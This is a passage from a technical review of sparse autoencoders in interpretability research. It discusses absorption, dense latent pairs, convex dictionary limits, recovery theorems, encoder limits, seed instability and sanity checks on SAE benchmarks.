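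Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption thus causes hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same problem, because their first groups of latents are in effect narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues propose weighting the inner groups less in the loss, so that the positive component from hedging cancels the negative one from absorption. In a toy dataset with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several, but not all, benchmark scores over both the standard and the Matryoshka design. The best weight depends on how often the concepts occur together, so no single weight can balance every pair of concepts.

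### Dense latents and what they track

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents (those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens), mostly in public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They found that dense latents tend to come in opposed pairs, whose atoms point in nearly opposite directions, as do their encoder rows. To measure this, they multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' atoms by that of their encoder rows, and scored each latent by its highest product with any other. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers found none. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2-small.

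Their main experiment tests whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. They took the dense latents of a TopK SAE at layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by those latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Both results held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

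This is good evidence that something in the activations is dense, but weaker evidence about the individual latents. The SAE might describe a dense subspace badly, and removing the subspace would then remove the bad description too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this. Dense latents are active together so often that the sparsity penalty does little to align them with the model's own variables, and the SAE may learn mixtures of those variables.

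The evidence is more direct for some latents. Certain dense latents track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which a model plausibly needs at every token. At layer 25, others lie in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts. Removing one such direction made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the rescaling that the model applies to its activations before predicting. The model therefore seems to use this direction to control how certain its predictions are.

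A third kind is harder to interpret. In the middle layers, one opposed pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text, and had another language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, the judgement was inconclusive in about 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. These latents may track the current topic, whatever it is, in which case no fixed label would describe them. Overall, the researchers explain less than half of the dense latents they found.

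### One variable, one latent or two

The variables may be real, but the pairing seems to come from the SAE. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear under AbsoluteTopK, an activation function that keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. He credits the result to Sun and colleagues, although the SAEs described in their paper use JumpReLU and TopK.

Dorrell also solves the case of a single variable exactly. Each input is one number, so a unit-length atom can only be +1 or −1. If λ is very small, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, and the L1 norm of the code is the distance from the input to the decoder bias. The best dictionary then minimises the total distance:

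| Data | Latents in use | Bias | Values of the active latents | Total L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 | One | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 | Two, opposed | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 8 |
| −3, −1, 0, 1, 4 | One | −3 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 16 |
| −3, −1, 0, 1, 4 | Two, opposed | 0 | 3, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 9 |

The median of a set of numbers minimises the total distance to them. In the first dataset, the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, so the median is the minimum. Every other value lies above it, so one latent is enough. In the second, values lie on both sides of the median, and because latents can't be negative, each side needs its own latent.

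Using more than two latents never helps. A separate latent for a cluster of unusually high values would have the same atom as the existing one, so it would bring no improvement. Dorrell optimised ten latents on data like these and only two became active. A one-layer encoder can compute the solution exactly, so in this case the result also holds for ordinary ReLU SAEs.

If the bias is the median, neither latent of a pair can be active on more than half of the inputs. Dorrell notes that this fits the dense latents in Gemma, which he says are never active more than 50 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues, however, cite earlier studies that found latents active more often than that.

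The theory also doesn't fully match the SAEs that show the pairs, because JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 and TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. For the second dataset, both dictionaries in the table have an active latent on four of the five inputs, so an L0 penalty doesn't favour the pair. It would favour the pair if many inputs lay close to the middle of the range, because a bias there would let both latents stay off with little added error. That is plausible for a variable with a bell-shaped distribution, but Dorrell's proof doesn't cover it.

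The two latents in an opposed pair can be two halves of one variable, split at a point set by the bias. Researchers who label each half separately would then report two concepts where the network has one quantity.

### Unlimited latents

The one-dimensional solution generalises to any number of dimensions, and the general form explains what happens to a dictionary as it grows. This generalisation starts with Bach and colleagues, who asked in 2008 whether dictionary learning would be easier without a limit on the number of atoms.

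Letting the dictionary grow makes the problem convex in one sense. If two dictionaries are combined and all their codes halved, the result reconstructs the average of the two original reconstructions, and its penalty is the average of the two penalties. The lowest possible penalty is therefore a convex function of the reconstruction, which makes the whole problem convex. The argument fails when the number of latents is fixed, because the combined dictionary must hold the atoms of both. Dorrell's version for non-negative codes likewise requires N(N+1)/2 latents. Bach and colleagues caution that an optimiser that adjusts atoms and codes directly may still meet local optima, however many atoms the dictionary has.

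They also found that an L1 penalty gives a trivial solution, in which each data point becomes an atom and its code has a single non-zero entry. They treated this as a defect and added a second penalty that keeps the dictionary small. In their simulations, the convex method still did worse than the ordinary one when the true dictionary was small and the codes were very sparse.

The trivial solution arises because replacing several active atoms with one merged atom lowers the loss. With unlimited latents, every input can have an atom that points straight to it from the decoder bias, so at the optimum each input activates at most one latent.

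Dorrell works out how many atoms this takes. Inputs on the same ray from the bias can share an atom, and inputs within λ of the bias need none, because encoding them would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The narrowest optimal dictionary therefore has one atom for each ray that contains an input more than λ from the bias. Two latents were enough in one dimension because a point on a line has only two rays from it.

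The position of the bias matters too. As λ approaches zero, the total L1 is the sum of the distances from the bias to the inputs, and the point that minimises it is the geometric median. Suppose the data form a cross, with the points −3, −1, 1 and 7 on each of two perpendicular axes. The geometric median is the centre of the cross, with a total distance of 24, and four rays reach all eight points. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), which has a total distance of 24.7 and needs a separate ray for every point. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on a cross-shaped dataset, only four became active. (For larger λ, the bias minimises a mixture that counts squared distance within λ and plain distance beyond it.)

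We can test whether a dictionary has reached this limit by adding a latent that is active on only one input, with its atom pointing along that input's residual. The same trade-off between error and penalty applies as for existing latents, so the new latent lowers the loss if the residual is longer than λ. If the dictionary is a local optimum and no residual is longer than λ, no dictionary of any size has a lower loss.

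For the data 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 with λ = 0.1, the best bias for one latent is 0.067. The residuals have length 0.067 at the three zeros and 0.1 at the other two points. None is longer than λ, so the dictionary passes. In general, if a share q of the inputs is at the minimum, the residual there has length λ(1 − q)/q. This exceeds λ when q is below one half, and adding a second latent then lowers the loss.

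The dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) fails because its best code for the input (2, 1) leaves a residual of length 0.112. Adding an atom in the direction of (2, 1) lowers the loss on that input from 0.4875 to 0.437.

### How far real dictionaries are from the limit

Widening an SAE can keep lowering its loss even after every concept in the network has a latent, so a very large dictionary may not be the complete list of concepts that some hope for. Suppose a network represents only two concepts, "red" and "square", which vary independently in strength. Two latents are enough to describe every input, but each ratio of red to square is a different ray, so the loss keeps falling as the dictionary adds latents for particular ratios. The dictionary eventually becomes a list of inputs instead of concepts. Researchers therefore can't use a falling loss to determine whether the newest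 latents represent new concepts or subdivide old ones, and they need another criterion for choosing the width.

SAEs in use are far from this end point. Sun and colleagues trained 32,768 latents on a billion tokens, or one latent for about every 30,000 tokens. Convexity would be guaranteed at 5 × 10¹⁷ latents. One atom per token would take a billion atoms, about sixty times as many as in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. The GPT-2-small SAE also fails the stopping test, since its λ is about 2.3 and its residual has a standard deviation of about 3 along its largest directions alone.

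The encoder may also prevent an SAE from reaching the limit of one latent per training input. A ReLU latent can be active on a single input only if that input lies outside the convex hull of all the others. An SAE that had memorised its training data would also be little use on new text. The limit is therefore better evidence of how extra latents tend to change a dictionary than of what any trained SAE contains.

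That push begins well before the limit, as the splitting of base64 among a few thousand latents showed. Chanin and colleagues note that even extremely wide SAEs seem to miss some concepts. The same dictionary can thus be too narrow for rare concepts, which it mixes into other atoms, yet wide enough to split common ones.

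## When training recovers features that are known to be there

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts to check a dictionary against. Researchers can instead assume that the activations come from a particular list of concepts, or generate artificial data from such a list, and ask whether training recovers it. The concepts are identifiable if every optimal dictionary must contain exactly those concepts, apart from differences in order and scale. A proof of identifiability needs assumptions about where the data came from, whereas Dorrell's conditions apply to any data.

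### What the theorems assume

Efficient algorithms can find the code for a signal that is a sparse sum of atoms from a known dictionary. Learning the dictionary at the same time is harder, and *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) found relatively little theory about when algorithms for it succeed. *Sparse and spurious* (2014), which studies the local minima of this harder problem for data with noise and outliers, still described the theory as in its infancy.

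Recovery theorems for SAEs usually assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with non-negative strengths. They add some version of three further assumptions:

- Sparsity: each concept is absent from a share S of inputs, with S close to 1.
- Independence: the presence of one concept gives no information about the others.
- Limited overlap: the dot products between different directions are small or negative.

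Something like this is necessary. If two concepts always occur together at the same strength, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them. The same is true if two concepts share a direction.

### One concept at a time

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simple SAE whose encoder rows equal its atoms, with no biases and no L1 penalty. They prove that the true directions are an optimal dictionary as the sparsity S approaches 1, if no two directions have a positive dot product and there are at least as many latents as concepts. In this limit, almost every input that contains any concept contains only one. For example, an input containing only the first concept, at strength 2, gives the first latent a pre-activation of 2 and every other latent a pre-activation of zero or less, so ReLU returns the correct code. Cui and colleagues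 note that TopK and JumpReLU can tolerate some positive overlap between directions.

Recovery can fail when several concepts are present. In one of their examples, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The most active latent belongs to the weakest concept. In another example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

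| Concept | True strength | Exact code with the lowest L1 | SAE's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Cui and colleagues call these failures feature shrinking and feature vanishing and present them as limits of SAEs, but the table shows two different problems. The three directions sum to zero, so the strength of 0.3 that all three concepts share cancels out in the activation vector, and no method could recover it. The difference between the last two columns comes from the encoder, and a better encoder would remove it. In the first example, the SAE already returns the best possible code.

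Cui and colleagues also claim that the true directions are the only solution in the limit when there are exactly as many latents as concepts. This can't be right in general. Suppose four concepts point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which meets all their conditions, and the four atoms are rotated 45 degrees from them. Each opposed pair of latents still reproduces the input's component along its own axis, so the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly without recovering any concept's direction. An L1 penalty would rule this dictionary out, because the penalty for a concept at strength 1 is 1.41 with the rotated atoms and 1 with the true ones. They leave out the penalty because some SAEs don't use one, but TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents instead. Sparse data aren't enough for recovery unless something in the SAE also favours sparse codes.

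Their claim about less sparse data has a similar problem. They state that the true directions remain optimal at any sparsity when those directions form opposed pairs or regular polygons. In the example with three directions, a dictionary of the true directions leaves a squared error of 0.03, while four latents along the axes would reconstruct every input exactly. The claim fails once the SAE has a fourth latent.

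Their experiments do show the general trend. When they trained SAEs on 200 artificial concepts in 20 dimensions, fewer concepts activated each latent as the concepts became rarer.

### Weighting the reconstruction error

For data that aren't sparse enough, Cui and colleagues propose giving each coordinate of the activation vector its own weight in the squared error. In the first example above, the second coordinate mixes two concepts and the first contains only one, so the second should count for less. In real activations, they can't see which coordinates mix concepts, so they use variance as a guide and give more weight where it is higher. On the artificial data, this brought the codes closer to the true strengths when concepts were common, with about the same reconstruction error.

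On the language model Pythia-160M, the strongest reported weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 points across 12 layers, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 6.9 points. A higher score shows that the latents became easier to describe, but they may not be any closer to the model's own concepts. The method also depends on some coordinates mixing fewer concepts than others, and there is no reason to expect this if the concepts' directions are unrelated to the axes.

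### One loss for many methods

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this approach to encoders that differ from the decoder and to methods other than SAEs. (The two papers share two authors.) They write all of these methods as one problem:

minimise the average of ‖y − Wσ(Ex)‖²

Here x is the input, y is the target and σ is an activation function that either keeps a pre-activation or sets it to zero. For an SAE, y equals x. A transcoder predicts the output of a component of the network from its input, and a crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers together. The theory again leaves out biases and sparsity penalties.

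When concepts are rare enough, inputs with a single concept dominate the loss, and Tang and colleagues replace it with a sum over concepts:

approximate loss = sum over concepts d of M_d ‖v_d − Wσ(Ew_d)‖²

The vectors w_d and v_d are concept d's directions in the input and the target. M_d is the probability that d is the only concept present, multiplied by its average squared strength. For n concepts, the approximation is provably off by at most n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared error on any input.

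This bound is weak. It equals C times the square of n(1 − S), which is the maximum average number of concepts per input. Tang and colleagues state the bound for values of n(1 − S) up to 1, but at 1 it equals C, which the loss can't exceed anyway. The bound guarantees an error below 1 per cent of C only when n(1 − S) is below 0.1, which means fewer than one concept for every ten inputs on average.

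### False minima, dead latents and absorption

Once we fix which concepts activate which latents, the approximate loss is convex in the decoder for any given encoder, and in the encoder for any given decoder. It isn't convex in both together, so training can stop at a false minimum. The loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each concept perfectly on its own. With more latents than concepts, many dictionaries can do this. Tang and colleagues give an example with four true concepts in which a dictionary has nearly zero loss, but none of its latents match any of the concepts.

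Their example of a false minimum has two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1. The first latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (0.5, 0.5), so it reconstructs both concepts as (0.5, 0.5). The second latent is dead, meaning no input activates it. The approximate loss is 1 if both values of M are 1, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower it.

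The mixed latent depends on an exact tie between the concepts. If the first concept were slightly more common, adjusting the encoder and decoder together would turn the latent towards that concept until it stopped responding to the second. But the second latent could stay dead, leaving the second concept without a latent. A latent that is off on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training can't revive it. This is a good explanation for why resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, helps: it gives dead latents new weights so that they can start learning again.

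Tang and colleagues' explanation for absorption is less convincing. They prove that a hierarchy of concepts can produce false minima in which one latent covers some of a general concept's subtypes and another covers the rest. If absorption is a failure of optimisation of this kind, a better optimiser should prevent it. But Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, which would mean that a better optimiser causes more of it. Tang and colleagues' theory can't be used to settle the question, because it has no sparsity penalty. The earlier toy experiments suggest that the penalty is the cause, since absorption appeared only when concepts were nested.

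### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues also built an artificial dataset, the Linear Representation Bench, with 1,000 independent concepts in 768 dimensions and no dot product above 0.1 between any two concept directions. Each concept is present in 1 per cent of inputs, so an input contains ten concepts on average, and only about 0.04 per cent of inputs contain exactly one. The benchmark is useful, but it doesn't test their theory under the conditions for which they proved it.

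Their remedy for false minima is feature anchoring, which takes some concept directions that the researchers already know and penalises chosen latents for departing from them. They count a concept as recovered if some encoder row is aligned with it above a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. These are some of their results for ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents and 100 anchors:

| Concepts | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors | Average best alignment with anchors |
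| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 0% | 100% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 85.5% | 0.29 |
| 1,200 | 0% | 30.6% | 0.23 |
| 1,400 | 0% | 8.6% | 0.21 |

I don't think these figures are reliable. If all 800 concepts have an alignment above 0.9, the average can't be 0.44, unless the two columns measure alignment differently. In the last row, 8.6 per cent is 120 concepts, and 100 of those could be the anchors.

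Anchoring produced smaller, more believable gains for the other SAEs, raising recovery by 2 to 7 percentage points for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK rose from 83.7 to 89.6 per cent when directions could have dot products of up to 0.5. If this test also used 100 random anchors, about 84 of them would have been recovered anyway, so the anchors account for only about 1.6 points of the 5.9-point gain. Anchoring seems to have helped with other concepts too.

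Scoring encoder rows instead of atoms may understate how well training recovers features in superposition. Anchoring also requires known concepts, and researchers most need an unsupervised method where few concepts are known.

### What one layer can't compute

An SAE can have the right atoms and still return the wrong codes. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-layer encoder cannot avoid this if there are more concepts than dimensions and any combination of up to K concepts can occur, where K is at least 2. Their proof relies on the pre-activations spanning no more dimensions than the activation vector has.

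We can see the problem by looking at one latent. Suppose its encoder row is e and its bias is a, and it should return the strength s₁ of the first concept. When the second concept is also present, at strength s₂, the pre-activation is

s₁(e · w₁) + s₂(e · w₂) + a

This equals s₁ for all strengths only if e · w₁ = 1, e · w₂ = 0 and a = 0. The row must therefore be at right angles to the direction of every concept that occurs with the first. In a plane, this is impossible if two such concepts have directions that aren't parallel, because only the zero vector is at right angles to both. In 768 dimensions, it is impossible if 768 such concepts have linearly independent directions.

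A better method lets latents inhibit one another, which subtracts overlap that a single layer can't remove. Each latent's value then depends on the others, so the method has to compute them together, usually by correcting its estimates repeatedly.

The gap closes if all atoms are orthogonal. It also closes if the atoms form opposed pairs along perpendicular axes, which allows twice as many atoms, as long as no input needs both members of a pair. Dorrell's more general condition, that no two atoms have a positive dot product, is enough when one concept is present at a time. When several are present, the atoms that are active together must also be orthogonal if the encoder uses the atoms as its rows. The three directions 120 degrees apart meet Dorrell's condition, but the encoder still returned (0.3, 0, 0) instead of (0.4, 0.2, 0).

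The impossibility result covers every combination of K concepts, but real data may contain far fewer combinations. For example, a latent for a chess opening may never have to detect it in an input that also contains a knitting pattern. Earlier proofs showed that ReLU autoencoders can recover a dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues point out that these proofs don't conflict with the impossibility result, because they cover only particular distributions or solutions near the true one, rather than all sparse signals.

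### What better inference gains

To measure how much a one-layer encoder limits an SAE, O'Neill and colleagues mostly used 16 artificial concepts in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time. They compared an ordinary SAE with three alternatives: an encoder with several layers, sparse coding (which searches for the best code for each input), and an SAE whose codes they optimised after training. They also tested the encoders separately from the dictionary by supplying either the true codes or the true atoms.

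The paper reports substantially better codes for little extra computation, and more interpretable features from GPT-2 when the encoder had several layers. The strengths of the artificial concepts were normally distributed, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent can't return a negative value, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to concepts that only add to a representation.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that closing the gap takes an encoder that is expressive enough and trained well enough. A trained SAE's poor code may therefore come from poor training of the encoder rather than from its having only one layer. A better encoder can also hurt when the SAE has to learn its dictionary at the same time, as happened with Matching Pursuit SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench.

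### When the number of active latents is wrong

The theorems assume sparse data, but whoever trains the SAE chooses how sparse its codes are. *Sparse but Wrong* tests what happens when the two don't match, using artificial data with 11 concepts present on average:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Every latent is affected, and latents for common concepts suffer most |
| 11 | The SAE learns the true concepts exactly |
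| 18 | Some latents mix concepts, but many are correct |

In a smaller test with two concepts present on average, even an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 caused mixing. Each atom gained a positive component of concepts that tended to occur with its own, and a negative component of concepts that tended not to occur with it.

An atom that mixes two concepts can lower the reconstruction error when too few latents can be active. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and equal strength, A occurs alone four times as often as with B, and only one latent can be active. If A's latent is the active one when both concepts are present, an atom along A leaves all of B in the residual. Ignoring the decoder bias, the atom that minimises the error is tilted about 13 degrees towards B. If two latents can be active, tilting the atom doesn't lower the error, because B can have its own latent.

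This result is a reason not to choose the sparsest SAE in the belief that it will be the easiest to interpret. If researchers have to guess, an L0 that is somewhat too high seems safer than one that is too low. But a single L0 may not suit every concept, and nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

### Larger tests with known concepts

SynthSAEBench includes correlated and hierarchical concepts, so it drops some of the theorems' simplifying assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that it reproduces several patterns seen in language models. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents, SAEs detect labelled concepts poorly, and raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision. This is evidence that linear concepts with correlations, hierarchy and superposition are enough to cause these problems, though the same patterns could have other causes in a real model.

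*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check the measures that researchers use when they don't know the true concepts. It trains 35 SAEs across five architectures and seven L0 values from 15 to 45. It adds damaged SAEs, with random weights or shuffled atoms, and an oracle that returns the true codes. A useful measure should rank the oracle above the damaged SAEs, and rank the trained SAEs by how well they recover the concepts.

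Each trained SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, so at least three quarters of the concepts can't have a latent of their own. This is probably more realistic for a language model than the theorems of Cui and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, which both assume at least as many latents as concepts.

### How far this applies to language models

The sparsity assumption is the easiest to misjudge. Each concept in a language model may well be very rare, but the theorems assume that each input contains few concepts in total. If a model has a million concepts and each is present on one token in 50,000, S is 0.99998, but the average token contains 20 concepts. The SAEs that Cui and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M allowed 32 active latents per token. Unless most of those latents were unnecessary, the model is far from the limit of one concept at a time.

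The condition on directions also fails if superposition is as extensive as most SAE research assumes. In 768 dimensions, at most 1,536 directions can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or less, but the GPT-2-small SAE that Dorrell tested has 24,576 latents. Independence fails for features in any hierarchy and for mutually exclusive categories such as the days of the week. Some concepts may not be single directions.

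These theorems therefore give almost no direct support for interpreting a latent in a language model as one of the model's own concepts. They don't count against it either, because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* recovered its concepts exactly with 11 present at a time, far outside the range of the proofs.

I think the theory is more useful for diagnosis. With artificial data, researchers can break one assumption at a time and see which errors follow, then look for the same errors in a real SAE. For example, a latent for a general concept may fail to fire on some of its cases when concepts are nested, and atoms may mix concepts when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails when concepts are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable if the failure persists across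 training settings, but the rankings on their benchmark changed a lot with those settings. Real activations could also be easier in some respects, for instance if most concepts occur with only a few others.

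## What a dictionary does and does not show about the network

An SAE latent's stability across training runs, its agreement with a human concept and its use by the network are separate properties, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a latent that researchers label "legal citations" may not appear in a second training run. It may activate on everything a lawyer would call a citation, or only on some citations. And the network may or may not use the latent's information to predict the next word.

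### Interpretable latents in random networks

We cannot infer from an interpretable latent alone that the network has learned the concept and uses it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways. One version replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. Another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

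For each SAE they sampled 100 latents. A language model described each latent from examples that activate it, then used the description to judge whether other texts were marked correctly where the latent was active. In the largest model, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by its interpretability scores.

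A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and most words are rare, so its activations inherit a sparse structure from the text. An SAE can learn a latent that responds to a single token, and such a latent is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained networks the spread increased with depth.

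SAEs therefore find something in trained networks that random ones lack, although the interpretability score doesn't measure it. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. A high score is poor evidence of learning when a latent responds to one word. It is better evidence when a latent in a late layer responds to many phrasings of the same idea, but the network might not use even that latent to make its predictions.

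### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its atom both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents, and two with 131,072 each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

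Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared latents also had good descriptions. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the latent for country names.

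Overlap also depends on the SAE. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These differences may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, found more than 90 per cent of latents in common.

A latent that doesn't reappear under a different seed could be noise or one of several ways to describe something real. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), but no atom in one pair has a similarity above 0.8 with an atom in the other. If the data fill the plane without favouring either pair, the seed may determine which pair the SAE learns.

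*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a similar atom in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

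Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

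As a group, though, the unstable atoms from one run lay in much the same subspace as those from another. This supports the idea that they are different descriptions of shared structure. But the subspace is large, so finding it again in another run is much less striking than finding the same plane. By one measure of effective dimension, it takes up 59 to 65 per cent of the space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable atoms. The explanation does hold in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the subspace of some low-dimensional concepts but not the concepts themselves.

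Instability is thus a good reason not to treat a latent as a basic unit of the network, but it is weak grounds for dismissing what the latent responds to. Stability does not prove that a dictionary is correct either. Archetypal SAEs keep every atom at or near an average of data points throughout training, which can make separate runs produce similar dictionaries even if those dictionaries are wrong.

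### Features that are missing or split

If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, the network may still represent it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) showed this by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2-small. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Adding one of these 657 to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Adding a latent that had a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

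One of the latents missing from the smaller SAE was for the phrase "make sure". When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 above its usual level, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 above. A researcher with only the smaller SAE might have wrongly concluded that GPT-2-small has no representation of "make sure". New latents of this kind kept appearing up to a width of 12,288, the largest in this comparison.

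If the concept is known in advance, a supervised classifier is a better test for it than a dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, a linear classifier could read a token's first letter, although the SAE latents rarely matched the letters. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If a linear classifier fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form.

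Comparing SAEs of different widths also gives reason to doubt that a network lacks hierarchy just because a dictionary splits a concept. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same transformer, and the base64 feature split in the wider ones. If each dictionary were taken at face value, the network would both have and lack a general concept of base64.

Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to look for general concepts inside specific latents. They described each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2-small SAE using about four atoms from a new set of 2,304. The latent for rugby broke down into parts including sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. Many of the new atoms resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on the network. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with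 20 per cent for guessing.

The meta-SAE result is good evidence that large SAEs combine ideas that smaller ones keep separate, and that the atoms of specific latents can still contain a general concept. It is weaker evidence about the network's own components. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, with the same tendency to merge and split concepts, and it left about 45 per cent of the variation in the atoms unexplained. It split one latent, for the Android operating system, into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. GPT-2-small may well associate Android with California, but that doesn't make Californian cities a component of its concept of Android.

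### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

SAEs can reconstruct activations well from a few latents and still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts present in each activation. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, one for each concept, and the correct average number active. When the concepts varied in frequency, all four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs found almost none of the rare concepts.

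The rarest of these concepts occurred about three times in a million inputs, so missing them is understandable. The result is more surprising when every concept was equally common. TopK then recovered 99.9 per cent of the concepts, which shows that the data contained enough information, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about two-thirds of the variance. TopK had been the less stable choice in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, so the most repeatable type of SAE need not be the most accurate. (The artificial test did not include SAEs with an L1 penalty.)

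Nobody can count recovered concepts in a real language model, so the same paper compares ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. One kind has random atoms that never change during training. Another has fixed random encoder rows. In the third, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the headline results:

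| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

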